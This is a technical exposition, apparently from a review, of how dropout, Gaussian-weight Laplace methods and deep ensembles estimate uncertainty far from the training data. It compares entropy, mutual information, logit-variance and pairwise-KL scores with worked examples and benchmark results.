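Dropout in earlier layers can make predictions vary between masks in ways that last-layer dropout cannot. Zeroing an early unit changes the inputs of later units, so some of them switch on or off, and the ray may end up in a different outer region. The later units' contributions can then change size from mask to mask, and units that were inactive under one mask can contribute under another.

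Early dropout can also produce a large spread with no disagreement. In a network with seven hidden layers of ten units each, equal positive weights, no biases and a dropout rate of 0.5 in every layer, the slope of the gap is proportional to the product of the seven counts of surviving units. Its standard deviation is nearly as large as its mean, so |m|/s is about 1.03 and the formula gives a confidence of 0.85. But the slope is positive whenever at least one unit survives in each layer, which happens in 99.3% of draws, so the true limit is above 0.99. Masks that change the size of the gap but not its sign increase s without changing any votes. Counting votes is therefore safer than relying on Φ(|m|/s) when dropout is applied in many layers.

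The formula is also unreliable when one unit dominates. Suppose one unit contributes +10 and nine contribute −1 each. Without dropout, the total is +1, so the network predicts class 1. At a dropout rate of 0.6, only 40% of masks keep the large unit, and nearly all the others predict class 2. The averaged prediction far from the data is then class 2, with a probability of about 0.59.

Some networks also apply dropout to the input. In a toy problem with two features and a dropout rate of 0.5, there are four equally likely input masks. One removes both features, so the prediction is the same for every input. Two others keep a single feature, so as the input moves away from the data along a ray, the masked input moves along one of the axes. Input dropout can therefore look effective in a two-dimensional plot, but an image with thousands of pixels almost never loses all of them.

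### Gaussian weights

Kristiadi and colleagues' Gaussian weights obey the same scaling, but unlike dropout, their method comes with a bound below 1 that holds on every ray. For two classes and a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights only, Kristiadi and colleagues proved that the limiting confidence is at most

σ(‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8))

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), μ is the vector of mean weights, ‖μ‖ is its length, and λ is the variance of the weights in the direction where they vary least. Neither μ nor λ depends on the input.

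The proof bounds the ratio of the mean gap to its standard deviation in the outer region. The mean is at most ‖μ‖ times the length of the vector of feature slopes, and the standard deviation is at least √λ times that length, so the length cancels and the ratio is at most ‖μ‖/√λ. A second theorem, which covers Gaussian distributions over all layers, replaces μ with the vector of input slopes in the trained network's outer region and also divides by a number that measures how strongly those slopes respond to changes in the weights.

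With 100 weights that each have a mean of 0.1, ‖μ‖ is 1. If the weights are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.5, the bound is 0.96. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the bound differs from 1 by about one part in ten million, which is too little to offer practical protection. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 on weights of 0.2 produces this second case, because each weight then has a mean and a standard deviation of 0.1.

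A Gaussian weight can change sign, and its spread need not depend on its size. Under dropout, by contrast, a weight's standard deviation is always proportional to the weight itself, so a weight of zero has no spread. This matters for units that the training data rarely activate. The data barely constrain their weights, so a Bayesian method should leave those weights nearly as uncertain as before training. If weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, has shrunk them towards zero, dropout gives them almost no uncertainty.

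Kristiadi and colleagues used approximations that affect how literally one can take the theorems. Two of them concern different steps:

- The gap is exactly linear in the last layer's weights, so Gaussian weights there give an exactly Gaussian gap. When they put a distribution on all layers, they instead approximated the network as linear in its weights near the trained values. Real draws of the weights may have different outer regions, and their slopes need not be Gaussian.
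- They replaced the average of σ over a Gaussian gap with a closed formula, known as the probit approximation. The theorems bound this formula, not the exact average.

For a Gaussian gap the exact limit is Φ(|m|/s), as it is for dropout when the slopes are roughly normal. The closed formula gives slightly lower values:

| Ratio of mean to standard deviation | Exact limit | Closed formula |
|---|---|---|
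| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.961 |
| 3 | 0.9987 | 0.992 |

Under the approximation, the averaged prediction gives the two classes equal probability exactly where the trained network does, so averaging never changes the predicted class. Monte Carlo dropout, however, can reverse a prediction, as the example with one dominant unit shows.

With a Gaussian method, someone still has to choose the spread. The Laplace approximation, which Kristiadi and colleagues used in their experiments, centers the Gaussian on the trained weights. Its spread depends on the curvature of the loss and on a prior variance, which expresses how widely the weights could vary before training. Raising the prior variance lowers confidence far from the data, but also near it, where high confidence may be justified. They chose a prior variance by optimizing for both accurate predictions on held-out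 data and high entropy on noise images. The proofs cover only two classes, and the evidence for more classes comes from experiments, including tests on scaled noise images.

### Why the confidence does not fall to 1/C

In their follow-up paper, Kristiadi and colleagues attributed the remaining overconfidence to the variance growing only as α². The ratio |m|/s therefore stays the same at every distance, and it is zero only if m is zero. With C classes, their approximation divides each class's mean logit by a quantity that grows in proportion to the logit's standard deviation. As distance increases, these quotients approach constants that usually differ between classes, so the probabilities remain unequal.

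They attributed the quadratic growth to the finite number of ReLU features. Beyond the last point where a feature switches on or off along a ray, the function is a straight line, and only its slope is uncertain. If further ReLU features, each with its own uncertain weight, kept switching on at regular intervals forever, each would add another possible change of slope, and the variance would grow as α³. The ratio would then shrink like 1/√α, and the confidence would fall to 1/C.

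Dropout has the same limitation. A finite network has finitely many masks, and under each mask the logits grow at most in proportion to α, so the variance across masks grows no faster than α². Apart from masks that leave the logits constant, the confidence falls to 1/C only if the votes split evenly among the C classes.

### Osband's objection

Ian Osband, a researcher at DeepMind, raised a more basic objection in 2016, arguing that the spread of dropout's predictions does not measure epistemic uncertainty. As Yang and Yee (2023) summarize it in *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task*, dropout estimates risk, Osband's term for aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as evidence accumulates, but dropout's spread need not shrink if the dropout rate is fixed.

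Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a corrected version of the argument. They took a very simple model, in which d units jointly estimate the mean of a random quantity, and trained it with dropout. If each unit survives with probability q, the prediction over random masks has mean μ and standard deviation

μ · √((1 − q)/(dq))

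For 100 units and q = 0.5, the standard deviation is a tenth of the mean, the same ratio as in the last-layer example, because all the units push the output in the same direction. This ratio does not depend on the number of observations, so an estimate near 5 has a standard deviation of about 0.5 after ten observations and still has it after a million. If the observations had noise with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of a Bayesian estimate would fall from about 0.3 to 0.001 over the same range.

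The same paper proves a more general lemma that covers any network. Copying every training example many times leaves the average loss unchanged, so the best weights and the spread over masks don't change either. Osband and colleagues admitted that the lemma is somewhat contrived. It also assumes that the penalty on large weights keeps its strength relative to the average loss. In the Bayesian version of dropout, that penalty shrinks as the dataset grows, so copying the data does change the solution, but it does this by letting the weights grow, which is not a way to reduce the spread.

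Suppose an agent uses dropout to choose between two slot machines that pay out with probabilities 0.50 and 0.51. It draws a fresh mask for each machine and plays the one with the higher prediction. If the standard deviation of each prediction is a tenth of the estimate, the agent will pick the worse machine about 44% of the time, however long it has played. A sound sampling method would make this mistake less often as it played more. Osband and colleagues proved that the losses from dropout keep growing in proportion to the number of plays. Their proof relies on masks that zero every unit for one machine, which are extremely rare in a wide network, and they called the resulting bound very conservative. They also trained a small ReLU network on a regression task and found that its dropout spread did not converge as the data increased, whereas an ensemble trained on resampled data behaved much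 more reasonably.

### Replies to the objection

The main reply is that the dropout rate should not be fixed. In *Deep Insights*, a chapter of his 2016 thesis, Yarin Gal worked this out for Bayesian linear regression, choosing the rate with the same objective as the weights. One term of that objective favours random masks and pushes the rate towards 0.5. The terms that measure fit to the data push it down, and they grow with the number of examples. In the limit of infinite data the best rate is zero, so the spread disappears, as it should.

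In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) turned this into a training method. They accepted that a model with a fixed rate can reduce its uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which eventually damages its predictions. Their method replaces each on/off mask entry with a number between 0 and 1, usually close to 0 or 1. The loss then has a gradient with respect to the rate, so the network can learn a rate for each layer. On noisy points from a straight line, the learned rates were near 0.5 in every layer with ten points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. Epistemic uncertainty was also lower with the larger dataset.

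*BFBrain* (2023), a physics tool that repeatedly adds training data where its classifier is uncertain, learns its dropout rates because comparing uncertainties between rounds would otherwise make little sense. Optimizing the rate is not always reliable. In one of the settings tested in *Deep Insights*, a rate of 0.5 scored better on the objective, although the network did better on test data with no dropout. Osband and colleagues replied that learning the rates improves the approximation but does not guarantee how quickly it converges or how close it gets to exact Bayesian inference.

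*Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) treats the dropout noise as part of the prior, the assumptions made before seeing data, rather than as an approximation to what the data imply. A fixed dropout rate is then natural, and Osband's criticism does not apply. This strengthens the theory, but averaging over fresh masks at a fixed rate still gives the same results as before.

Learning the dropout rate can worsen overconfidence far from the data. If more training examples lower the rate from 0.5 to 0.2 and the balance of contributions stays at 55 against 45, the limiting confidence rises from 0.84 to 0.977. As the rate approaches zero, the limiting confidence approaches 1 on every ray where the contributions do not cancel exactly. Yet the extra examples may all lie near the origin and provide no evidence about the network's behavior at α = 1,000. A good method would become more certain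 near those examples and stay uncertain elsewhere, but each layer uses the same rate in both regions. This constraint also causes problems in the gaps between clusters of training data.

*Rate-In* (2024) loosens this constraint by setting the dropout rate for each input and layer at prediction time, based on how much information dropout destroys in the layer's output. This improved calibration on synthetic data and medical images. A rate set this way could in principle rise far from the data, but in the last layer it would still have no effect along a ray where all the units push the output in the same direction.

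## Entropy, mutual information and disagreement as uncertainty scores

Far from the training data, predictive entropy and mutual information approach the same value, which depends only on the share of members that predict each class. If all members predict the same class, both scores fall to zero, roughly the same as for a clear, familiar input. The members' logits may still differ enormously, but the softmax removes the difference.

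### Formulas

An ensemble returns M probability vectors for each input, but an alarm compares a single number with a threshold. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) treats the choice of that number as a research question largely independent of how the predictions are made. As before, pₖ⁽ᵐ⁾ is the probability that member m gives to class k, and p̄ₖ is the average over members. Logarithms are natural, so entropies are in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats).

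- Predictive entropy: H = −Σₖ p̄ₖ ln p̄ₖ. It runs from 0, when the average is certain, to ln C, when it is uniform.
- Average member entropy: A = −(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₖ⁽ᵐ⁾ ln pₖ⁽ᵐ⁾.
- Mutual information: I = H − A.
- Class variance: V = (1/(CM)) Σₖ Σₘ (pₖ⁽ᵐ⁾ − p̄ₖ)².
- Logit variance: with two classes, the variance over members of the logit gap g⁽ᵐ⁾ = z₁⁽ᵐ⁾ − z₂⁽ᵐ⁾. With more classes, one can subtract each member's mean logit and then average the variances over classes. Skipping the subtraction would count offsets that have no effect on the probabilities.

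Researchers usually interpret H as total uncertainty, A as its aleatoric part and I as its epistemic part. Mutual information is also the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the members' predictions from p̄. KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only when they are identical, so I is zero exactly when all members give the same probabilities. Mutual information cannot exceed ln M, which is 1.61 for five members, however many classes there are.

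Class variance behaves much like mutual information. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) shows that the variance is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in a series expansion of mutual information.

### Three ensembles of five members

Consider three invented ensembles for a two-class problem:

| | All at 50/50 | Confident, split 3 to 2 | Confident, unanimous |
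|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gaps | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8, 9, 10, −11, −12 | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.001 |
| Average member entropy | 0.693 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.672 | 0.0001 |
| Class variance | 0 | 0.240 | 0.00000001 |
| Logit variance | 0 | 101.4 | 2.0 |

Mutual information completely separates the 50/50 ensemble from the split one, whereas predictive entropy barely separates them. The unanimous ensemble scores near zero on every measure except logit variance.

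### Limits along a ray

A two-class member with a large gap g has an entropy of about (1 + g)exp(−g), which is 0.0005 at g = 10. Along almost every ray the gap grows in proportion to α, so the exponential wins and the member's entropy goes to zero. The same happens with more classes. Hence A tends to 0, and H and I both tend to the entropy of the vote shares:

−Σₖ vₖ ln vₖ

Class variance tends to (1/C) Σₖ vₖ(1 − vₖ). With five members and two classes the limits are:

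| Votes | Predictive entropy and mutual information | Class variance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 0.673 | 0.24 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.16 |
| 5 to 0 | 0 | 0 |

For Monte Carlo dropout, the vote share of class k becomes πₖ, the probability that a random mask votes for class k. Members whose logits are constant far from the data are again an exception, because their entropy stays constant there too.

The earlier example with five members and three classes, whose votes end up as 1, 3 and 1, shows the approach to the limit:

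| α | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.433 | 0.419 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 1.050 | 0.267 | 0.783 |
| 100 | 0.950 | 0.002 | 0.949 |

Almost all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric at α = 1 and as epistemic at α = 100. This shift would happen whatever the labels far from the training data were like. If they were coin flips, the true aleatoric uncertainty would be large, but A would still be close to zero at α = 100.

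When all members of an ensemble confidently predict the same class, these scores are close to zero, and an input far from the training data can score lower than the training data itself. For example, a familiar input with a logit gap of 5 in every member has a predictive entropy of 0.040, whereas a distant input with gaps of 8 to 12 has 0.001. A detector that flags high entropy would therefore rank the distant input as more familiar. Ulmer and Cinà proved that these scores level off, and in this case they level off at zero.

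### Logit variance far from the data

In the outer region, member m has a logit gap of αuₘ + bₘ. The variance over members is

α² Var(u) + 2α Cov(u, b) + Var(b)

so it grows as α² whenever the slopes differ, even if they all have the same sign. Suppose that five members have slopes of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, with no biases. They are unanimous at every distance:

| α | Logit variance | Class variance | Mutual information |
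|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.0008 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 200 | below 10⁻³⁰ | below 10⁻³⁰ |

The softmax causes the difference. With two classes, the derivative of the probability p with respect to the gap is p(1 − p), so for a modest spread of gaps, the variance of the probabilities is about [p(1 − p)]² times the variance of the gaps. Far out, p(1 − p) shrinks like exp(−αu), where u is a typical slope of the gap in α. This decay outweighs the α² growth in the variance of the gaps.

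A detector based on logit variance would flag inputs far enough along every ray where the members' slopes differ, and independently trained networks are very unlikely to have exactly equal slopes. No score computed from the limiting probabilities can do the same. But there are several reasons for caution.

The distance at which logit variance flags an input as unfamiliar depends on how much the ensemble members' slopes differ. If the threshold is set at 2, the highest variance on familiar inputs, the ensemble above passes it just beyond α = 10. If the standard deviation of its slopes were 0.01 instead of 0.14, it would not pass the threshold until about α = 141.

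Logit variance also depends on the overall scale of the logits. A familiar input that the members classify with gaps of 8 to 12 has a variance of 2, the same as the distant input. Members trained for different lengths of time may have logits of different sizes everywhere, which raises the variance on easy inputs too. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gap removes the effect of scale, but it also removes the signal, since this ratio is 0.14 at every α in the example.

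*JUCAL* uses the spread of the logits in another way. It moves each member's logits away from the ensemble's mean logits before applying the softmax:

adjusted logits = [(1 − c₂) · mean logits + c₂ · member's logits] / c₁

c₁ is an ordinary temperature, and c₂ increases the disagreement between members when it is above 1. *JUCAL* chooses both by minimizing the cross-entropy on held-out data, then averages the adjusted probabilities. c₂ has little effect where the members' logits nearly agree, so it mostly affects regions with few data. On a synthetic two-dimensional problem, the uncertain region widened with distance, while those of the plain and temperature-scaled ensembles did not widen enough.

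c₂ can change members' votes along a ray. In the example, the mean slope is 1, so the member with slope 0.8 gets an adjusted slope proportional to 1 − 0.2c₂. It switches class when c₂ exceeds 5, and the ensemble's limiting confidence drops from 1 to 0.8. The member with slope 0.9 switches when c₂ exceeds 10. No finite c₂ is large enough for every ray, because the slopes may be too similar. The held-out data used to set c₂ normally come from the training distribution, so they provide little evidence of how large it should be at α = 100.

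### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

Critics of the equation H = A + I accept that it is an identity but object to calling A aleatoric and I epistemic. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) considers a learner that knows nothing about a two-class problem, and represents its beliefs by a uniform distribution over class probabilities from 0 to 1. This learner's mutual information is only 0.19 nats, and the remaining 0.50 nats of its entropy count as aleatoric. A learner that is sure the answer is deterministic but undecided between the two classes has the maximum mutual information, 0.69 nats, even though it surely knows more than the first.

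Wimmer and colleagues concluded that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. Far from the training data, if an ensemble's members are confident but evenly split, the score is the highest possible for two classes, which is at least a useful warning. If the members all agree, the score is zero, even though the training data gave them just as little information about that region.

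They also doubted the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, because it averages the members' entropies, and each entropy is only that member's estimate of the noise. The average can therefore be too high or too low when data are scarce. They tested this on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), using ten-member deep ensembles and a Laplace approximation, and increased the training set from 1% to 100% of the available images. In three of the four combinations of dataset and method, the estimate started high and fell as the training set grew, even though the noise in the labels did not depend on the size of the sample.

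Wimmer and colleagues also objected to treating total uncertainty as the sum of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. They argued that total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum before any training. If both are measured on a scale with the same maximum, the aleatoric part must then be zero, even though the labels may be noisy. In their view, the difference between total and epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the true noise.

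How uncertainty divides between A and I also depends on the method. Wimmer and colleagues trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed them random polygons. The deep ensemble raised both parts. The Laplace approximation raised almost only the epistemic part, and its total uncertainty was about five times as high.

### Comparing members with each other

*Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2023) attributes the fault to comparing each member with the average prediction, p̄. Mutual information treats p̄ as if it were the truth, but there may be no plausible model that makes that prediction. If three members are sure of class 1 and two are sure of class 2, the average is 60/40, which none of them predicts. The paper proposes comparing members with each other instead, by averaging the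 KL divergence over all pairs. This score is never smaller than mutual information.

The pairwise score also has a different limit. If two members are certain of opposite classes, their divergence is about the size of a logit gap, so it grows in proportion to α. The split ensemble in the table of three ensembles scores about 4.9, and multiplying all its gaps by ten would raise this to about 49. The pairwise score keeps part of the information that mutual information loses, and Ulmer and Cinà's theorem does not cover it. But it still goes to zero when all members predict the same class, because their probabilities then converge to the same vector faster than the gaps grow.

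A score that can grow without limit can be inconvenient, since one pair of members can dominate the average. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) classifies nine such measures according to which model makes the prediction and what stands in for the truth. The score is guaranteed to be finite only when the average prediction stands in for the truth.

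### Short-run learning and long-run uncertainty

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* defines uncertainty in terms of the decision someone has to make, as the lowest expected loss that any choice can achieve under the model's predictions. This is the entropy for logarithmic loss and the variance for squared error. The epistemic part is the amount by which unlimited further data would reduce this expected loss.

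By that definition, mutual information is only an estimate, possibly a bad one, because it relies on the current model to predict the further data. The paper found large errors when there were few observations, even in very simple models that could be updated exactly. An ensemble far from its data is an extreme case. If all its members confidently predict class 1, it also predicts that new labels there will all be class 1 and will add no information.

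In the same paper, mutual information was a better estimate of how much the next observation would reveal about the model's parameters than of the long-run reduction in uncertainty. This helps to explain its success in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled next. In the paper's experiments, mutual information led to better choices than predictive entropy, even though predictive entropy was the better estimate of the long-run reduction.

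This advantage does not always hold. Schweighofer and colleagues ran active learning with five small networks at a time. On MNIST, mutual information and predictive entropy did equally well. On pictures of clothing, predictive entropy did better, and mutual information was no better than choosing examples at random.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) relates mutual information to the Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine a model's parameters. It also separates uncertainty due to the choice of training examples from uncertainty due to randomness in training. Deep ensembles capture only the second kind, because all members see the same data, but it appeared to be the larger of the two. This supports using disagreement as an uncertainty score, though disagreement cannot help where every member learns to predict the same class.

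### Which score best detects unfamiliar inputs?

Researchers usually test an uncertainty score by measuring how well it separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 classes from the large photograph collection ImageNet. They tested the networks on nine unfamiliar datasets, including pictures of plants and animals, textures, medical images and random noise. The table shows averages over the nine datasets. The false-positive rate is measured at a 95% true-positive rate, and lower is better.

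| Score | AUROC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 0.860 | 62.1% |
| Predictive entropy | 0.882 | 58.0% |
| Average member entropy | 0.881 | 57.5% |
| Mutual information | 0.835 | 78.8% |
| Average energy | 0.902 | 43.4% |

Mutual information did worse than a single network. Xia and Bouganis explained that when members are individually unsure, there can be little confident disagreement between them. Mutual information I is at most ln C − A, so a high A limits it. They thought ensembles improve detection because the members make different mistakes about which inputs are unfamiliar, and averaging their scores cancels some of these mistakes.

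The exception was ImageNet-O, a set of photographs chosen because a trained network is confidently wrong about them, where mutual information did best. Distant inputs on a ray are a more extreme case because every member is almost certain about them. In that limit, average member entropy, which did so well in the table, is useless because it goes to zero. Mutual information then equals predictive entropy, so it does just as well.

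The energy score, −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ), did best overall. Xia and Bouganis averaged it over members. It is high when the logits zₖ are small. Along a ray it behaves like −α times the largest slope, so if any class has a positive slope, energy falls without limit and the input looks more and more familiar. With ten classes and slopes of random sign, this would happen on 99.9% of rays. A logit score that works well on unfamiliar photographs may therefore fail badly on inputs far from the training data.

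In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested whether A and I measure different things. They implemented 19 methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and 12 of these methods produce a spread of predictions that can be split into A and I. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between A and I was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means that both rank the images in the same order. Some correlation is natural because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

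They then tried to distinguish ImageNet photographs from slightly corrupted versions. For each method they tested up to 14 ways of turning predictions into a score, and the best score often did not measure disagreement. For a shallow ensemble, which shares one network body between several output layers, using the epistemic part instead of the best score removed its whole advantage over an ordinary network. The high correlation between A and I applies to ordinary photographs and moderate corruption. It cannot persist along rays, since A vanishes everywhere while I still varies with the votes.

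Schweighofer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 after testing ensembles of ten networks on 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image datasets. Measures of total uncertainty, including predictive entropy, did best on average, and an epistemic measure did best on only one pair. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, however, epistemic measures were better at intermediate severity and about equal at the highest. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) also reports that mutual information was clearly the worst score on CIFAR-10, and suggests that the Gaussian prior over the weights may be the cause.

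Other tests favour disagreement. In their 2023 paper, Schweighofer and colleagues used ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that mislead classifiers. The AUROCs were:

| Method and dataset | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Pairwise KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, ImageNet-O | 0.631 | 0.682 | 0.720 |
| Dropout, ImageNet-A | 0.795 | 0.829 | 0.860 |
| Ensemble, ImageNet-O | 0.703 | 0.717 | 0.718 |
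| Ensemble, ImageNet-A | 0.887 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

Comparing members with each other helped dropout much more than it helped the ensemble of separately trained networks. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) likewise found mutual information the more informative score when networks trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 were tested on images from CIFAR-10. A deep ensemble's mutual information was 3.2 times as high on the unfamiliar images as on familiar ones.

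These results conflict less than they appear to, because disagreement tends to do well when each member is confident on the unfamiliar inputs, and entropy when each is unsure. ImageNet-O fits this pattern best because its images were selected for receiving confident predictions. However, the tests were not designed to check this pattern, and they also differ in their networks and datasets.

Some comparisons include only epistemic scores. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) reports that mutual information was the best of three such scores with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, but warns that the ranking may depend on the kind of shift. One of the other two scores is zero whenever the members' top classes agree, and in that case it ignores differences in their probabilities. *probly* (2026) used only epistemic scores to compare methods on ImageNet. Deep ensembles clearly beat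 a single network, while evidential models, each a network trained to output a distribution over class probabilities, were among the worst.

*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) ran a small test on tabular data from hospital records. It trained a five-member ensemble on 44 features of intensive-care patients and measured how well different scores identified newborns as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.701 for low confidence, 0.752 for mutual information, 0.750 for a variance score, and 0.753 for the paper's own score, which divides each class's variance by its mean probability. With only one trained ensemble, the last three are effectively tied. Far along a ray, the paper's score would depend only on how many classes receive votes, so a 4 to 1 split would get the same score as a 3 to 2 split.

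The variance score had the largest average increase on newborns, 2.72 times against 2.32 for mutual information, but it did not separate the groups any better because it also varied more within each group. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026) trained three networks to outline brain tumours and then degraded the scans. The variance of the members' probabilities rose by 23% under a severe brightness distortion and 31% under severe blur, while a single network's uncertainty rose by only about 5% under the brightness distortion. These increases do not establish how well the variance would detect degraded scans, because Shet and colleagues did not measure how often a threshold on it would have picked one out.

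## Why independently trained networks agree or disagree far from the data

Along a ray, a member's vote depends only on its slopes in the outer region. Training determines some parts of those slopes and leaves others at their random starting values, and members can disagree only where enough of that randomness remains. Neither method measures how far an input lies from the training data. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, a comparison of uncertainty methods for networks that stand in for engineering simulations, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) warn that an ensemble helps with unfamiliar inputs only if its members happen to respond differently to them.

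Linear models show how this works without the complication of ReLUs.

### Least squares and the random start

Take a linear model with output w·x and train it by gradient descent on the squared error. Let the target be +1 for class 1 and −1 for class 2, so that the output can serve as a logit gap and its sign is the model's vote. Each training step changes the weights w by a multiple of

Σ (yₙ − w·xₙ) xₙ

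where xₙ and yₙ are the training inputs and targets. This is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so no step can move w in a direction perpendicular to all of them. With a small enough step size, gradient descent ends at

w = w* + Pw₀

Here w* is the shortest weight vector that achieves the lowest possible error, and Pw₀ is the part of the random initial weights w₀ that is perpendicular to every training input. All ensemble members share w*, but each has its own Pw₀.

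Suppose there are two training inputs, (1, 0) in class 1 and (−1, 0) in class 2. Then w* is (1, 0). The second feature is always zero, so training never changes the second weight. If five ensemble members start with second weights of 0.5, −0.4, 0.2, −0.9 and 0.1, they keep those values, while the first weight ends at 1 in all five.

| Ray through | Slopes of the five members | Votes | Limiting confidence |
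|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 5 to 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1.5, 0.6, 1.2, 0.1, 1.1 | 5 to 0 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 2.0, 0.2, 1.4, −0.8, 1.2 | 4 to 1 | 0.8 |
| (1, 3) | 2.5, −0.2, 1.6, −1.7, 1.3 | 3 to 2 | 0.6 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5, −0.4, 0.2, −0.9, 0.1 | 3 to 2 | 0.6 |

All members predict the same class on the ray through (1, 1), even though it leaves the training data as fast in the unseen direction as in the familiar one. In a very large ensemble whose starting weights are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the share of members that predict the same class as w* on the ray through (1, r) is Φ(1/(σr)). Here 1/(σr) is the same ratio of mean to standard deviation that governs dropout. With σ = 0.5, the ensemble's confidence tends to 0.977 at r = 1, 0.84 at r = 2 and 0.69 at r = 4.

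Real features are more often nearly constant than exactly constant. Gradient descent does learn weights for nearly constant features, but slowly. In a principal direction where the average squared input is λ, each step with learning rate η multiplies the remaining differences between members' weights by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is 0.0001, about 90% of the difference is left after 1,000 steps and about 0.005% after 100,000. Stopping early therefore preserves some disagreement in directions where the training inputs hardly vary.

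Weight decay removes the disagreement. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, and the training loss does not oppose this shrinkage in directions absent from the data. All members then converge to the same weights. In the example, the second weight goes to zero, so the confidence stays at 0.5 on the ray through (0, 1) but tends to 1 on every ray with a nonzero first component, including the one through (1, 100).

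Common training recipes apply enough weight decay to shrink a weight that no training input affects to almost zero. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained photograph classifiers for 350 passes through the data with a weight decay of 0.0005, momentum of 0.9 and a learning rate that started at 0.1 and dropped in two steps. Under those settings, such a weight would shrink by a factor of more than a trillion.

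### Logistic regression and the maximum margin

Squared error has its minimum at finite weights. Cross-entropy does not if a linear model can separate the classes, because doubling the weights of a separating model always lowers the loss. The weights therefore keep growing, and only their direction can settle. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that from any starting point, after t steps of gradient descent with a small enough step size,

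w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

where ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The vector ŵ is the maximum-margin solution, meaning the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a gap of at least 1 in favor of its true class. Its decision boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

The reason is the exponential in the loss:

1. An example that the model classifies correctly with a gap g contributes to the gradient in proportion to about exp(−g).
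2. As the weights grow, all the gaps grow, and the examples with the smallest gaps dominate. An example with a gap of 10 counts about 150 times as much as one with a gap of 15.
3. Later steps are therefore almost entirely combinations of the examples nearest the boundary, and the maximum-margin solution is built from exactly those examples.
4. The random start stays the same size while the total keeps growing, so its influence on the direction fades.

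The slope along the ray through x is (ŵ·x) ln t + ρ(t)·x. Unless ŵ·x is zero, the first term eventually outgrows the second in every member, so all the members predict the same class. Soudry and colleagues found that with more than two classes, each class has its own such vector ŵₖ, so the members converge on the class with the largest ŵₖ·x. Training with cross-entropy therefore pushes the members towards agreement even without weight decay, whereas training with least squares does not.

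"Eventually" can be a very long time, though, because ln t grows so slowly. In the two-feature example, ŵ is (1, 0) and the second weight again keeps its starting value. With a learning rate of 1, the first weight is about 6.9 after 1,000 steps and 13.8 after a million. The fourth member, with a second weight of −0.9, votes against the others' shared fit on rays through (1, r) once r is large enough:

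| Training | First weight | Fourth member dissents above | Average confidence over random rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, to convergence | 1 | r = 1.1 | 0.75 |
| Logistic, 1,000 steps | 6.9 | r = 7.7 | 0.95 |
| Logistic, 1,000,000 steps | 13.8 | r = 15 | 0.98 |

The last column gives the limiting confidence, averaged over random rays, in a different setting: a very large ensemble with many features, where the data occupy only a few dimensions. If the learned part of the weight vector has the length L given in the second column and the random start has length 1, this confidence is 1/2 + arctan(L)/π. Some disagreement remains after a million steps because, in many dimensions, a random ray is nearly perpendicular to any given vector, including ŵ.

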